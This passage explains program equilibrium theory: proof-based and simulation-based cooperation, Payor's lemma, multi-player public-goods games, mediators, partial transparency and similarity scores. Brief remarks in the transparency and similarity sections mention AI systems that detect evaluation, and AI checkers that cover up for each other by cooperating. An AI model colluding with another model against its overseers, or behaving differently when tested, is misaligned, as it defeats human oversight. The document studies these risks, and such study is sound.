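Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot solve this problem, provided that they do not respond to a deviation by never halting. Any chain of simulations has to end, and a program can detect a defection only in a chain shorter than its own. Let L be the greatest length that pirate 1's chains reach with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that pirate 1 defects whenever its chain has length L or more. To deter this, pirate 2's chains would have to be longer than L with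 probability at least 3/4. Pirate 2 could then defect in those cases, and to deter that, pirate 1's chains would have to be even longer with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the definition of L.

These results cover different numbers of players:

| Result | Players | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Original ε-grounded programs | Two | Private |
| Fortnow's folk theorem | Two | Random strings in the authors' files |
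| Cooper and colleagues' folk theorem | Any finite number | Shared list |
| Their folk theorem for payoffs that add up | Any finite number | Private |
| Their proof that no full folk theorem exists | Three in the counterexample | Private |

Tennenholtz's programs can sustain cooperation among the pirates without a shared list, because comparing files reveals any deviation with certainty. Simulation works even when the programs' code differs, but it can't sustain some of the equilibria that comparing files can. Oesterheld thinks it is still an open question whether two players without shared randomness can use simulation to achieve every efficient outcome that gives both more than their minimax payoffs.

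### Matches between proofs and simulations

Authors who have never spoken might choose different methods, so it matters whether a program that searches for proofs would cooperate with one that runs simulations. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that FairBot and the ε-grounded program do cooperate:

1. If PA proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
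2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, which either cooperates at once or copies FairBot.
3. Therefore, if PA proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, it does. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this, and both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC, which searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, cooperates with both. For the ε-grounded program, step 2 is already the proof CIMCIC needs.

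The original PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, so it defects against an ε-grounded program, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld changes the test to require defection with probability at least θ. With ε = 0.1, the programs cooperate if θ is 0.9 or less, but not if it is 0.95. With suitable values, all four kinds of program cooperate with one another, and any pair is an equilibrium. The limit on ε is 1/2 with the payoffs used here and 2/3 with the payoffs in Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

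This is some of the best theoretical evidence that the cooperation doesn't depend on matching code, since the programs differ in method, not just in spacing. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. But the proofs ignore limits on computation, and the ε-grounded program usually has to run its opponent's proof search to copy the result, so a mixed match can be as slow as one between two proof-based programs. Researchers designed all four programs to reward cooperation, so the result doesn't show how often other authors would write compatible programs.

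### What readable code adds to repetition

The link with tit for tat makes program equilibrium look less like an isolated result. Cooper and colleagues prove their folk theorem by translating programs into strategies for a repeated game, so what game theorists know about repeated games also applies to programs that meet only once.

But the link also gives critics an argument. The standard folk theorem for repeated games already shows that sufficiently patient players can cooperate without seeing any code. If two firms deal fairly with each other for years, the prospect of future business may be enough to explain it. Readable code makes a difference where that prospect is missing or too weak:

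| Situation | Can steady cooperation be an equilibrium without readable code? | With readable code that nobody can secretly replace? |
|---|---|---|
| One round | No | Yes |
| 100 rounds, with the end known | No | Yes |
| No fixed end, δ below 1/2 | No | Yes |
| No fixed end, δ at least 1/2 | Yes | Yes |

For example, if δ is 0.3, constant defection against tit for tat yields 2.4 per round, more than the 2 from cooperating. Against FairBot, a defector gets 1 from the first round on, so cooperating is better whatever δ is.

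Readable code does not help the players choose among equilibria, since the folk theorems for programs and for repeated games allow essentially the same range of payoffs. FairBot also needs more information than tit for tat does in a repeated game, because it must have the other player's decision procedure before anyone acts, rather than just the other player's last move. Cooperation between long-standing partners is therefore weak evidence that they reason about each other as these programs do. Stronger evidence would be cooperation in a one-time deal, or in the last round of a long relationship, after each party had inspected how the other makes decisions.

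## Games with more than two players

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved that two FairBots cooperate, wrote that he did not believe "this sort of reasoning" carried over to multi-player games. The remark is in a comment under his own LessWrong post, *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. He posted as cousin_it, but *Controlling Constant Programs*, a follow-up from the same year, credits the model to Slepnev by name.

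Slepnev used "multi-player" to mean any game with more than one player. His example was a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs changed slightly so that the players were no longer in the same position. His argument should therefore be kept separate from the question of what happens when a third player joins.

### Slepnev's argument

The program in Slepnev's post looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I choose action A, I get payoff U", and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. This works when the program can read its whole environment and nobody else in that environment is making a decision. Slepnev warned in the post that the method would fail badly if one program used it to reason about another.

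Suppose two of these programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and PA proves that they will choose the same action. Each program can then prove "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 1", so it should cooperate. But to apply Löb's theorem, PA would have to prove that the program will in fact cooperate. If PA were inconsistent, the program would also find a proof of "if I defect, I get 42" and would defect. PA can rule this out only by proving its own consistency, which it cannot do.

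Exact copies in a symmetric game avoid this difficulty because PA can prove from their code that they must act alike. This fails if mutual cooperation is worth 2.1 to Row and 2 to Column, because the two programs are then solving different problems. FairBot also avoids the difficulty, since it doesn't compare payoffs. It cooperates as soon as it finds one particular proof, whatever else PA might prove. Slepnev drew this distinction and pointed out that his earlier cooperative program had not been maximising anything.

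Slepnev also had a more general reason to doubt that a payoff-maximising program could cooperate with its copies in every game. Running such a program against itself would produce a single correct outcome for every bargaining problem, and he thought it extremely unlikely that such a solution exists. The exception was games in which players can pay each other, where he thought the *Shapley value* gave the correct outcome. It gives each player the average of what they add to the group over all the orders in which the players could join.

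Players who can enforce an outcome must still choose one. This problem already arises when two players schedule a meeting, so it is no reason to think that FairBot's method is limited to two players.

### Payor's lemma

FairBot's rule extends to a group in which each program cooperates if and only if PA proves that all the others do. Let E be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". The argument from Löb's theorem for two FairBots works for a group of any finite size, with E in place of "A and B".

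James Payor found a shorter route that does not go through Löb's theorem. *Payor's lemma* states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof takes five steps:

1. PA proves x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. So if x has a proof, "□x → x" has one too. In symbols, PA proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x. Together with step 2, this gives □x → x.
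4. PA has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, PA proves x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) interprets the lemma as a statement about a group of people, where x means "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will. The lemma's assumption is that the group cooperates if someone can prove that it is trustworthy. Step 3 of the proof shows that the group is trustworthy, step 4 shows that this is provable, and step 5 concludes that the group cooperates.

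To use the lemma, Critch has each member cooperate if it can prove that a proof of E would be enough to make E true. When all the members follow this rule, PA proves □(□E → E) → E, and by the lemma they all cooperate. The members can use different proof systems if each system extends PA. "A proof of E" in the rule then means that every member's system proves E.

Payor's proof uses only two of the three facts about PA that Löb's theorem needs, and no specially built self-referential sentence. By Critch's count, it takes about 6 lines of logic instead of 18. But the shorter proof does not produce any new cooperation when proofs have no length limit and all the members use PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □E → E exactly when it proves E, so Critch's rule and the group version of FairBot always lead to the same actions. This also makes Critch's rule unexploitable.

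One reader of Critch's work noticed that the rule might let a member cooperate even if everyone else defected. The statement "if E has a proof, then E is true" also holds when E has no proof, so a member who could prove that E has no proof would satisfy the rule and cooperate. This can't happen when proofs can be any length, because PA, if consistent, never proves that a statement is unprovable.

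A member can end up cooperating with a group of defectors when proofs are limited in length. Suppose the rule is "cooperate if you can prove that a proof of E with at most 10 characters would make E true". E itself takes more than 10 characters to write, so the member can easily prove that no such proof exists. The condition then holds trivially, and the member cooperates. A bounded version of the rule therefore needs an inner limit large enough that a member cannot rule out all the proofs within it. Critch sketched a bounded version of the lemma in reply to a question, but had not yet worked out the lengths.

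### Probabilities in place of proofs

Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on a choice between PA and PA+1, as it does for PrudentBot. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* considers this a defect and suggests that Payor's lemma would adapt better to programs that work with probabilities.

This is because Löb's proof combines two provable statements to derive a third, and that step can fail when the statements are only probable. Suppose a program accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 0.9. It might accept both P and "if P, then Q" with a probability of 0.92 each, but the probability of Q could then be as low as 0.84, so it might have to reject Q. Payor's proof only moves from P to Q when "if P, then Q" is a theorem, in which case Q is at least as probable as P.

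In the probabilistic version of the lemma, □ₚx means that the program gives x a probability above p. The program must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which easily leads to paradox. Paul Christiano described a consistent way to do this in 2012, and both rules that Payor's proof uses hold in his system.

Suppose three programs in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma have thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Each program assigns a probability to the statement "if the probability that everyone cooperates is above 0.9, then everyone cooperates", and cooperates if that probability is above its own threshold. A probability above 0.9 exceeds all three thresholds, so the lemma applies with p = 0.9, and everyone cooperates. The same argument works for any number of programs, with p set to the highest threshold.

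The result allows for uncertainty about mathematics but not about which program another player will run, because the lemma still assumes that everyone's rule is a known theorem. No computer can calculate the required probabilities exactly, either. *Payor's Lemma*, a community reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version as an approach that may or may not work.

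### Free riders in a group of three

All these rules require unanimity. A player loses little by this in a two-player game, because defecting is already the best reply to a defector. In a larger group, refusing to cooperate with a defector also hurts the members who would have cooperated.

Take three players who each have 1 to keep or contribute. Every contribution pays 0.6 to each of the three players, including the contributor. Economists call this a *public-goods game*, and someone who benefits without contributing is a *free rider*. A player's payoff depends on what the other two do:

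| Number of others who contribute | Player contributes | Player keeps the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1 |
| One | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1.8 | 2.2 |

A player always gets 0.4 more by keeping the money, so without readable code nobody contributes and each player gets 1. They would get 1.8 each if they all contributed.

The unanimity program contributes if and only if it proves that both others do. The threshold program contributes if and only if it proves that at least one other does. By Löb's theorem, three unanimity programs all contribute, and so do three threshold programs. They come apart when someone submits DefectBot, which here always keeps its money:

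| Programs | Payoffs with the unanimity program | Payoffs with the threshold program |
|---|---|---|
| Three conditional programs | 1.8 each | 1.8 each |
| Two conditional programs and DefectBot | 1 each | 1.2 each, and 2.2 for DefectBot |
| One conditional program and two DefectBots | 1 each | 1 each |

Under unanimity, an author who switches to DefectBot drops from 1.8 to 1, so full contribution is an equilibrium. But a single DefectBot also prevents the other two authors from getting the 1.2 each that they could have had by continuing to contribute. The threshold program avoids that loss, but this removes the deterrent. Either opponent of an author who submits it can go from 1.8 to 2.2 by submitting DefectBot, so full contribution is no longer an equilibrium.

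With threshold programs, two contributors and one free rider are in equilibrium. Neither contributor gains by leaving, because the other would then stop contributing too and both would get 1. There are three such equilibria, one for each possible free rider, and every author prefers the one in which they free ride. If two authors try to free ride at once, everybody gets 1. If each author tosses a coin between the threshold program and DefectBot, they average 1.3 and both programs do equally well.

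Adding players does not remove the conflict. Suppose ten players use the same payoffs, and each program contributes if it can prove that at least six others do. Full contribution gives each player 6, but a lone defector gets 6.4. Players continue to gain by defecting until there are three free riders, who get 5.2 each, and seven contributors, who get 4.2 each. One more defection would end all contributions. The rule is meant to tolerate up to three failures, but it also gives players a reason to defect until three of them have done so.

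Unanimity becomes more fragile as the group grows. If each program failed independently at the 30% rate that Oesterheld guessed for a tournament, three programs would all work about 34% of the time, and ten would all work about 3%.

### Partial punishment

Randomness can soften the conflict between deterring free riders and tolerating failures. Consider a program for the three-player game with two rules:

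1. If it proves that both others contribute for certain, it contributes.
2. Otherwise, if it proves that at least one other contributes with probability at least 2/3, it contributes with probability 2/3.

When three of these programs play each other, they all contribute. If DefectBot replaces one, the other two contribute two-thirds of the time and get an average payoff of about 1.13. DefectBot averages 1.8, the same as its author would have got by cooperating. The proof doesn't have to show that the search in rule 1 fails, because the program contributes with probability at least 2/3 either way. For many other programs with a fallback, having to show that a search fails is a difficulty.

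With ten players, the gain is much larger. When one player defects, the other nine can keep contributing with probability 25/27, or about 93%, without making defection profitable. They then average about 5.07 each, compared with 1 under unanimity.

The right probability depends on the payoffs and the size of the group, so the programmers have to agree on it or all calculate it in the same way. If one program falls back to 0.6 and another requires 2/3, both may contribute nothing. Partial punishment makes a group less vulnerable to one broken program, but requires more prior agreement among the programmers who write the working ones.

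### Coalitions

In a group, a strong equilibrium has to withstand joint changes of program by any coalition of authors.

Unanimity passes this test in the public-goods game. Two players can get at most 3.6 between them, which they already get when everyone contributes, so they cannot both gain by switching.

Some games have no strong equilibrium, even when the players' programs can read each other's code. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* describes three pirates with ten gold coins. Each proposes a division, and if at least two propose the same one, it takes effect. Otherwise, all the gold goes overboard. However they divide the coins, one pirate gets at least four, and the other two can agree to take those coins for themselves. The third pirate's program may be able to prove that this will happen, but it can't stop the other two.

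Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied when a reliable third party could help. Their *mediator* offers to play on behalf of anyone who asks, according to a rule announced in advance, but cannot force anyone to take part. Barasz and colleagues cite this work as an answer to the problem of coalitions in program games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone:

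| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and if both players delegate, no joint change can make both better off. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this a *strong mediated equilibrium*.

Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* summarises two results for games in which all the players are in the same position. If such a game is *balanced*, a strong mediated equilibrium exists, and it gives the players the highest possible total. Roughly, a game is balanced if the players can divide that total so that no coalition could secure more by itself. The public-goods game is balanced, because two players on their own can secure only 1.2 each. The pirates' game is not balanced, because any pair of pirates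 can secure ten coins, and giving each of the three pairs ten coins between them would take fifteen in all.

The other result concerns coalitions of at most k players and does not require the game to be balanced. An equilibrium that withstands such coalitions, again with the highest possible total, always exists if the number of players is divisible by k! (1 × 2 × … × k). An even number of players is therefore enough for coalitions of up to two, a multiple of 6 for up to three, and a multiple of 24 for up to four. With other numbers of players, such an equilibrium might not exist. Tennenholtz remarks that the Israeli parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so the result covers coalitions of up to five there.

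### From mediators to programs

*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) defines a mediator as a list that specifies, for every possible set of delegating players, how the mediator will act for them. The players could all submit a file containing this list. Each copy would check which other players had submitted the file and look up what to do. This extends Tennenholtz's earlier construction, in which the file only had to deal with one deviator.

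A mediator can also make one random choice for the whole group, whereas separate programs would need a shared source of randomness to do this. In an example from Davis and colleagues, ten players each send a job to one of two machines. The left machine always delays a job by 1.1. The right machine delays each job by 1 if all ten use it, and by nothing otherwise. The right machine is always better for the individual, so everyone uses it and the delays add up to 10. A mediator can reduce the total to 1.1 by sending one randomly chosen job to the left machine. If anybody refuses to delegate, the mediator sends all the other jobs to the right machine, and the player who refused waits at least 1 instead of 0.11 on average.

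This works for any number of players because their jobs are the same size. When the sizes differ, Davis and colleagues found that a mediator can fail to achieve the best arrangement even with two players. In one of their examples, the small job has size 1 and the large one has size 2.41. The delay on the fast machine equals the total size of the jobs there, and the delay on the slow machine is 3.83 times the total size. If each job's delay is weighted by its size, the best arrangement puts the small job on the slow machine and the large one on the fast machine, for a total of 9.66. The small job would then wait 3.83, but its owner can guarantee a wait of at most 3.41 by choosing the fast machine. The owner therefore refuses the arrangement, and the lowest total a mediator can achieve is 11.66, about 21% higher.

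Better programs cannot overcome this obstacle either, because no equilibrium of a program game gives a player less than their minimax payoff. It also supports the part of Slepnev's comment about unequal payoffs. A group of ten identical players can be easier to organise than two unequal ones.

The mediators in these examples only know who has delegated to them. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, showed that mediators with more information can reach fair and efficient outcomes that withstand coalitions in a much wider class of games. A program that reads everybody's code has this kind of information because it can also predict what players outside the agreement will do. However, a mediator is a single party with one rule, and programs need some other way to arrive at a common rule.

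### How the work grows

The proof for Critch's group rule must show that each member cooperates if the group is provably trustworthy, and then apply the lemma, which takes a fixed number of steps. If these facts about the members take about equally long to prove, the proof's length is proportional to the number of members. Every member has to check the whole proof, so the total work grows with the square of that number. Ten members check 100 facts in total and a hundred members check 10,000, which is manageable for a computer that already has the proof.

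Adding members makes the proof much harder to find by blind search. If each new member adds 100 characters to the proof, and each character can be any of 100 symbols, one more member multiplies the number of strings to search by 10²⁰⁰. A group therefore needs a shared proof template even more than a pair does. Members can also search for proofs about each other individually rather than about the whole group. Critch notes that this can work too, but the proof is longer because it has to cover what one member can prove about another's proofs about a third.

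Protection against coalitions can also require a list with an entry for every non-empty set of players, which means 7 entries for three players, 1,023 for ten and more than 10³⁶ for 120. If the players are interchangeable, only the size of the set matters, so 120 entries are enough for 120 players. If they are all different, the programs' authors need a short rule that generates the entries, and they have to agree on that rule as well.

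### What survives of the objection

Proof-based cooperation works for groups of any finite size, not just two players, using either Löb's theorem or Payor's lemma. Cooper and colleagues get a similar result with simulation-based programs.

Slepnev's own claim is better supported. The proofs work because an author has already chosen which joint outcome the program should look for. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* makes a similar criticism of Critch's rule, a fixed strategy for a game its author already knows. A program told only to maximise its payoff in an unfamiliar game has no outcome chosen for it in advance.

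Agreements are harder to design for larger groups, because the programmers must decide whose cooperation the agreement can do without as well as what it should achieve. This choice doesn't arise in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. With three players, a rule that tolerates no defectors means one broken program deprives everyone of the benefits of cooperation, while a rule that tolerates one defector lets one player exploit the other two. PA can prove that the programs follow either rule.

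## Seeing only part of the other program

The programs described so far receive their opponents' complete source code, and that code is what runs. Critics consider these conditions very hard to meet in any real situation. Code can appear to do one thing but do another. Programmers miss bugs even in code they can read in full, and attackers use some of those bugs to turn a small fault into a large one. The code shown might also differ from the code that runs.

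For programs that rely on proofs, substituted code is a worse problem than disguised code. DUPOC defects against any code it cannot analyse, so disguise can deprive both authors of the benefits of cooperation, but it does not let anyone exploit DUPOC. When code is substituted, proofs about the displayed program do not apply to the one that runs.

Opponents don't have to catch every substitution to deter it. Suppose an author displays FairBot but runs DefectBot, and the opponent notices with probability d and defects. The author gets

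3(1 − d) + d = 3 − 2d,

which is no more than the 2 from honest cooperation if d is at least 1/2. This is the formula for defecting against tit for tat, with d in place of the discount factor δ. With these payoffs, catching half of all substitutions could be enough, provided that authors cannot tell in advance which ones the opponent will miss.

### Changes that the opponent cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues propose a model of *partial transparency*, in which a program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each, instead of its opponent's source code. They call this list a belief. A fixed rule determines which list each program produces. If the list always gives probability 1 to the actual opponent, the result is the ordinary program game. If every program produces the same list, the programs get no information about each other, and their authors are in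 effect choosing actions in the base game.

Authors can end up back in the base game even when their programs reveal a good deal. An author has *undetectable deviations* if they can always change what their program does without changing the list that the opponent's program receives. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both authors have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which neither author randomises lead to exactly the same outcomes as those of the base game. The argument is short:

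1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium, but Row could get more in the base game by changing only Row's action.
2. Row can submit a program that takes the better action and produces the same list.
3. Column's program receives the same list as before, so it takes the same action as before.
4. Row gains by switching programs, so the two programs were not in equilibrium after all.

In the other direction, every such equilibrium of the base game survives, because the authors can submit programs that always take the equilibrium actions.

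In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Even one author with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation, because that author's program must defect in any equilibrium of this kind. The other author would get 0 by cooperating with it, but can always get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot.

The theorem supports the objection about substituted code. If the opponent sees only a displayed file, and the author can run any other program in its place, FairBot's proofs cannot sustain cooperation, however detailed the file is. The opponent needs evidence that connects the file to the program that runs.

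Testing a program without seeing its code has a similar weakness. If an opponent knows only how the program behaves on test inputs, the program's author can change its behaviour on all other inputs. Tests can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. Duclaux and colleagues note that the same concern arises with AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

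### Acting on an uncertain view

In the rule that Duclaux and colleagues tested, a program that receives a list of possible opponents adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them. It cooperates if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 that they call its *caution*. This rule makes DUPOC exploitable, because the actual opponent may be one of the programs it would have defected against.

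Their experiment used two players and a library of eight programs. To construct the lists, they measured how different the programs are and gave more probability to programs closer to the actual opponent. The behavioural measure counts the opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the code's length.

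For example, suppose that a program faces DUPOC, and that each difference in behaviour divides a listed program's probability by three. The list then looks like this:

| Program on the list | What it does | Differences from DUPOC | Probability | Would DUPOC cooperate with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Cooperates if it proves that the opponent cooperates | 0 | 71.9% | Yes |
| TitForTatBot | Copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot | 2 | 8.0% | Yes |
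| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 2 | 8.0% | No |
| CUPOD | Defects if it proves that the opponent defects | 2 | 8.0% | No |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 3 | 2.7% | No |
| EBot | Cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot but cooperates with CooperateBot or a program that mirrors it | 4 | 0.9% | No |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 5 | 0.3% | Yes |
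| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot | 5 | 0.3% | No |

If the program reading this list is also DUPOC, the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of 80.2%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

To compare the two measures, Duclaux and colleagues defined a program's *transparency* as the average share of the uncertainty about its identity that the information removes. It takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one of eight equally likely programs, so a transparency of 1/3 corresponds to the answer to one such question. The list in the example corresponds to a transparency of about 0.59. They tested every level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, using a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and looked for equilibria in which both players always cooperate. These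 are the lowest levels at which they found one:

| Caution | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. At caution 0.8 on the behavioural measure, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, and full cooperation becomes one at 0.48. More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. Cooperation needs less transparency on the code measure when programs are not very cautious, but less on the behavioural measure at caution 0.8 and 0.9.

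Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. At and above each threshold, every population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges on the behavioural measure, where they cycled between programs and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time. The research aimed to prevent cooperation as much as to produce it. If two AI systems are supposed to check each other's work, they can cooperate by covering up for each other, so their designers may want them to know less about each other.

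The thresholds depend heavily on the rule for acting on the lists. At caution 1, the rule makes full transparency necessary, because at any lower transparency all eight programs, including DefectBot, have some probability, and only CooperateBot would cooperate with all eight. But at every transparency above 0, the actual opponent is the most likely program on the list. A program that trusted the top entry would therefore always identify its opponent correctly, and could cooperate just as it does with full transparency. The thresholds measure how much transparency these cautious programs need, which can be far more than the minimum that cooperation requires.

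The first cooperative equilibrium also need not rely on proofs. The outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues list for the eight programs imply that, with caution 0.8 on the behavioural measure, full cooperation first appears at 0.48, between two copies of TitForTatBot. Just below 0.48, TitForTatBot cooperates with DUPOC, but DUPOC is too unsure of TitForTatBot to cooperate back, so an author could gain by switching from TitForTatBot to DUPOC. At 0.48, DUPOC becomes sure enough to cooperate, and the author no longer gains by switching. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other only from about 0.58.

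A library of eight chosen programs also leaves out most of what an author might submit. Even with full transparency, adding two programs that each defect only against one particular proof-based program reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation from 100% to 97.5%. Two of the pairings depend on the unsolved problem of proving that a search fails. The thresholds above assume that such proofs do not fit within the budget. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency and is impossible between them. Duclaux and colleagues therefore claim a single threshold only for the case where the proofs do not fit.

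### Random actions are not hidden code

The probabilistic version of DUPOC from Critch and colleagues cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. The two programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, because each defects with probability at most 1 − q. This might suggest that cooperation survives uncertainty.

With the payoffs used here, each author gets 1 + q, or 1.9 when q is 0.9. An author who lowers their program's chance of cooperating below q loses the opponent's cooperation and gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. But both programs see each other's complete code, and only their actions are random. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions with an imperfect view of each other might cooperate in a similar way. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it covers uncertainty about what a known program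 will do, not about which program is running.

### A single number in place of the code

Programs might also cooperate after seeing only a score for how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies this possibility. A mediator who wants to enable cooperation could provide the score, or the programs might see that their authors used the same code base.

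In the main example, each author chooses a numerical threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, which each program receives separately. If both authors choose 1, both programs always cooperate.

Suppose Row lowers the threshold to 0.75. The gap is now 0.25, so Row's program cooperates only if its error is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. Column's program still has a threshold of 1 and cooperates if its error is at most 0.75, which happens three-quarters of the time. With the payoffs used here, Row gains 0.5 by cooperating half as often and loses 0.5 because Column cooperates a quarter less often. Row breaks even, so mutual cooperation is just barely an equilibrium.

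When Row cooperates less, Column's cooperation falls by half as much. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so Row breaks even by lowering the threshold. If cooperation raised the other player's payoff by 3, Row would lose by lowering it. The payoffs of 1 and 2 are also why an opponent has to notice substituted code at least half the time.

The distribution of the error also matters. If the error follows a bell curve and the payoffs are the ones used here, both authors must choose the same threshold in equilibrium, and it cannot be above the peak of the curve. Even in the best such equilibrium, each program cooperates only half the time.

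*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves a folk theorem for two players. With a suitable score, any outcome that gives each player more than the minimax payoff can occur in equilibrium. The proof uses a score of 0 if the opponent is exactly the agreed program and 1 otherwise. CliqueBot applies the same test but does the comparison itself. The theorem therefore shows that seeing only a score can be enough, but not that an ordinary measure of similarity would work. If the score carries no information, the only equilibria are those of the base game.

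Natural measures of similarity can make it easier to choose an equilibrium than full source code does, since full source code allows a great many, but they help only when the players are in the same position. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that in symmetric games where each player's payoff is a sum of contributions from the players' actions, some intuitive conditions on the similarity score leave only one Pareto-efficient equilibrium outcome, with equal payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then cooperate with the same probability. Programs had more trouble learning to cooperate. Those that started at random and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting, but those first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents could reach partial cooperation.

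In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models similarity scores before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%. One defected at every score. However, some models also cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable, and two responded to scores that were random noise.

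In the theory, an author who changes a program also changes the score that the opponent sees, which deters defection. In the test, however, the score was a fixed number that a model's choice could not affect. Kundu and colleagues found that many models still treated a high score as evidence that the other side would make the same choice. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless score is not protected against defection, since an opponent could defect without changing the score.

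### Expecting the other side to notice

People may expect their intentions to show, even though they do not read one another's source code. Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, used this idea, which they credit to Halpern and Pass, to explain why people cooperate in games where each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Standard game theory treats players as *opaque*, so one player's switching strategies doesn't affect what the others do. A *translucent* player thinks the others may notice the switch. For example, someone who decides to defect might worry that the other player will sense their guilt.

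With the payoffs used here, suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability b, but thinks the other would notice a decision to defect with probability d and then defect too. Cooperating gives the player 2b on average and defecting gives 1 + 2b(1 − d), so cooperating is at least as good when b × d is at least 1/2. If the player is sure of the other's cooperation, d has to be at least 1/2. If b is 0.6, d has to be at least about 0.83.

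These numbers are the player's beliefs, which could be wrong. A player who overestimates how much their face gives away will still cooperate. This makes translucency a plausible explanation of one-shot cooperation between people, but a weak basis for agreements, because a player who learns to hide the signs has no reason to keep cooperating. Capraro and Halpern report that the approach reproduces many regularities in how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and several other games, including public-goods games.

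Critch and colleagues agree that partial visibility is closer to real dealings between institutions. They object, however, that the results assume common knowledge that the players are rational, including in situations that do not arise. This criticism applies best to the equilibrium version of the theory. *Translucent Players* (2016), a later version of the paper, acknowledges that translucent equilibrium needs strong assumptions about rationality and beliefs, but says its main results do not depend on them.

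### Paying to look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other player's program and see what it will do before choosing an action.

In the trust game described earlier, player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2, who receives 6 and either returns 4 or keeps everything. Without simulation, player 2 would keep everything, so player 1 sends nothing. Suppose player 1 can pay 30 cents to simulate player 2's program and see what it will do. If player 1 always paid, player 2 would always be fair, so player 1 would have no reason to pay. But if player 1 never paid, player 2 would always be greedy. In equilibrium, player 2 is greedy 10% of the time, and player 1 simulates two-thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money unchecked. Player 1 then averages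 3.60 dollars and player 2 averages 2, compared with 3 and 0 without simulation. If a simulation costs more than 75 cents, it is not worth paying for, and player 1 again sends nothing.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* gives examples in which easier simulation benefits both players, benefits only the one who simulates, or harms both. In the harmful case, two players could gain by working together, but player 2 has to protect some money with a password. If simulation is too difficult, player 1 does not try to guess the password, and they collaborate. If it is easy, player 1 can simulate player 2's choice of password and steal the money. Player 2 expects this and refuses to collaborate, so both would prefer simulation to be too difficult to use.

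## Whether people and institutions act like programs that read each other

People and institutions usually find out something about each other before they make a deal, but they may cooperate for different reasons than two FairBots do. They might have learned that the other side is honest, signed a contract, or decided that cheating would lose them future business.

### The artificiality objection

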